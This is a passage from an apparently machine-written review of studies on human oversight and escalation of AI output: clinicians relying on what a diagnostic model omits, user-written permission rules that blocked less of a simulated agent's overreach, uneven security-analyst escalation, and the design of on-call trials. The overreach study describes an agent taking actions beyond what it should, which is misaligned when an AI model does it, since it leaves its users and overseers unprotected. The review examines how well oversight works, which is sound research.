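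Clinicians may have assumed that a patient didn't have a condition if the model didn't mention it, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that an omission didn't mean this. The conditions the model did mention may also have distracted them from others. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

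The researchers tested for significance only against the cases without AI, which always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected that comparison. They didn't test the difference between showing and withholding predictions, which random assignment supports best. The withholding was also unrealistically accurate, because the system used the correct diagnoses to decide what to hide. A real confidence score would show some wrong predictions and hide more of the right ones.

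Suppose an operations agent reports that memory is the likely cause of a slowdown and doesn't mention the network because it couldn't tell whether the network was involved. If engineers react as these clinicians did, some will stop considering the network. A line such as "network not ruled out, check the packet loss" might prevent that, though the study didn't test such wording.

Both experiments undermine the common practice of evaluating deferral by using answers people gave without AI for the cases where the model defers. In the wildlife study, this method would have underestimated how well people performed when they were told only that the model had deferred. In the clinical study, it would have missed the extra untreated patients.

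### Letting people write the rules in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested something closer to an escalation policy by varying how people supervised an AI agent. Participants went through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. One group used a standard human-in-the-loop arrangement. Another first wrote four rules that determined which actions the agent had to ask about.

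People with rules of their own seemed to guard their interests less well and to look less carefully at the actions that still reached them. Among the first 94 participants, the group with rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the human-in-the-loop group (95% confidence interval: 10 to 40 points). When the agent did ask, people with rules approved an estimated 67% of actions, compared with 40% in the other group.

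Each person's rules determined which actions they saw, and the group with rules had only 16 members at that stage, so the second result doesn't show that writing rules makes people lenient. Still, the experiment doesn't support the hope that people will be stricter about the requests a policy leaves for them. The agent's tasks were simulated, so no one risked losing customers by taking time to decide.

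### Four analysts with the same kind of queue

An earlier section mentioned the security analysts in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* who escalated very different shares of the same alerts. The study had four analysts at a telecommunications company, who made 13,798 valid decisions on four sets of past alerts, without seeing any model's scores. Three of them reviewed the same 2,000 alerts, of which 49.6% were real threats according to the company's earlier verdicts:

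| Analyst | Alerts escalated | Escalated alerts that were threats | Threats escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 62.2% | 79.7% | 99.9% |
| A2 | 17.2% | 13.9% | 4.8% |
| A4 | 24.2% | 51.3% | 25.1% |

A1 found nearly every threat but raised about 250 false alarms. A4 did about as well as someone choosing alerts at random. A2 did much worse than chance, since about half of a random selection would have been threats. A result so far below chance suggests that A2 understood the task differently or had a different idea of what deserves escalation. Analysts could also mark an alert as needing more information, and the table doesn't count those alerts as escalated.

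The remaining analyst, A3, varied just as widely from one set of alerts to another, escalating every threat and nothing else in one set but only 35% of the threats in another. The sets contained different kinds of alert, so accuracy seems to depend on which analyst reviews which kind, an assumption behind learning to defer.

These sessions were very different from normal incident response. Analysts had about 45 minutes for 2,000 alerts, or little more than a second each, so they probably dealt with similar alerts in groups. An engineer who spends ten minutes on a proposed fix might agree with colleagues far more often.

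The study didn't vary the load, so it can't show that anyone got tired. But its results make it hard to defend using a single reliability curve for a whole team. A1 and A2 differed by 95 points on the same alerts, more than the 80 points that Turan's simulated reviewer loses between fresh and exhausted. A team with these people could gain more by changing who reviews than by reducing the number of reviews.

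A pooled curve can also show fatigue where there is none. If a strict reviewer usually works the start of the night and a lenient one the end, the team's combined accuracy falls through the night even if neither reviewer's accuracy changes. Giving each reviewer their own starting level and estimating a shared rate of decline would avoid this mistake without requiring a full curve for each person. The model may not need a decline term for some reviewers, since large declines were rare among the image annotators whose records Mou and colleagues used.

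The study had only four analysts, though, so even thousands of decisions can't show how much reviewers differ in general. Based on the three analysts who saw the same alerts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average share of threats that similar analysts would catch runs from 0% to 100%.

### Engineers on call

A search of research preprints found no study that randomly assigns escalation policies to on-call engineers. Companies may have run such trials without publishing them. The closest is the Amazon trial by D'Antonio and Xie, which tested only one policy.

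Trials with technical staff are possible. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, randomly assigned 162 identity administrators, who manage employees' access to company systems, to work with or without a Microsoft agent. Accuracy was 48% higher with the agent, and tasks took 43% less time at the same accuracy. The trial, which Microsoft ran on its own product, tested whether having an agent helps but not when an agent should ask for a decision. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on human intervention in Alibaba's customer service, but those workers answer customers' questions and don't repair software.

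Such a trial would be very hard to run in operations because there are so few faulty proposals. At the Amazon team's rate of about 14 incidents a week, an agent that is wrong 11% of the time produces around 1.5 faulty proposals a week. A comparison the size of the fatigue test in the previous section, with about 50 faulty proposals on each side, would take roughly 32 weeks per policy, even if every faulty proposal reached a human. One team would need about 64 weeks to compare two policies. A weekly rotation like Amazon's would at least help control for differences between engineers. Each of eight engineers would be on call about eight times in those 64 weeks, and the team could assign each of them four weeks of each policy in random order.
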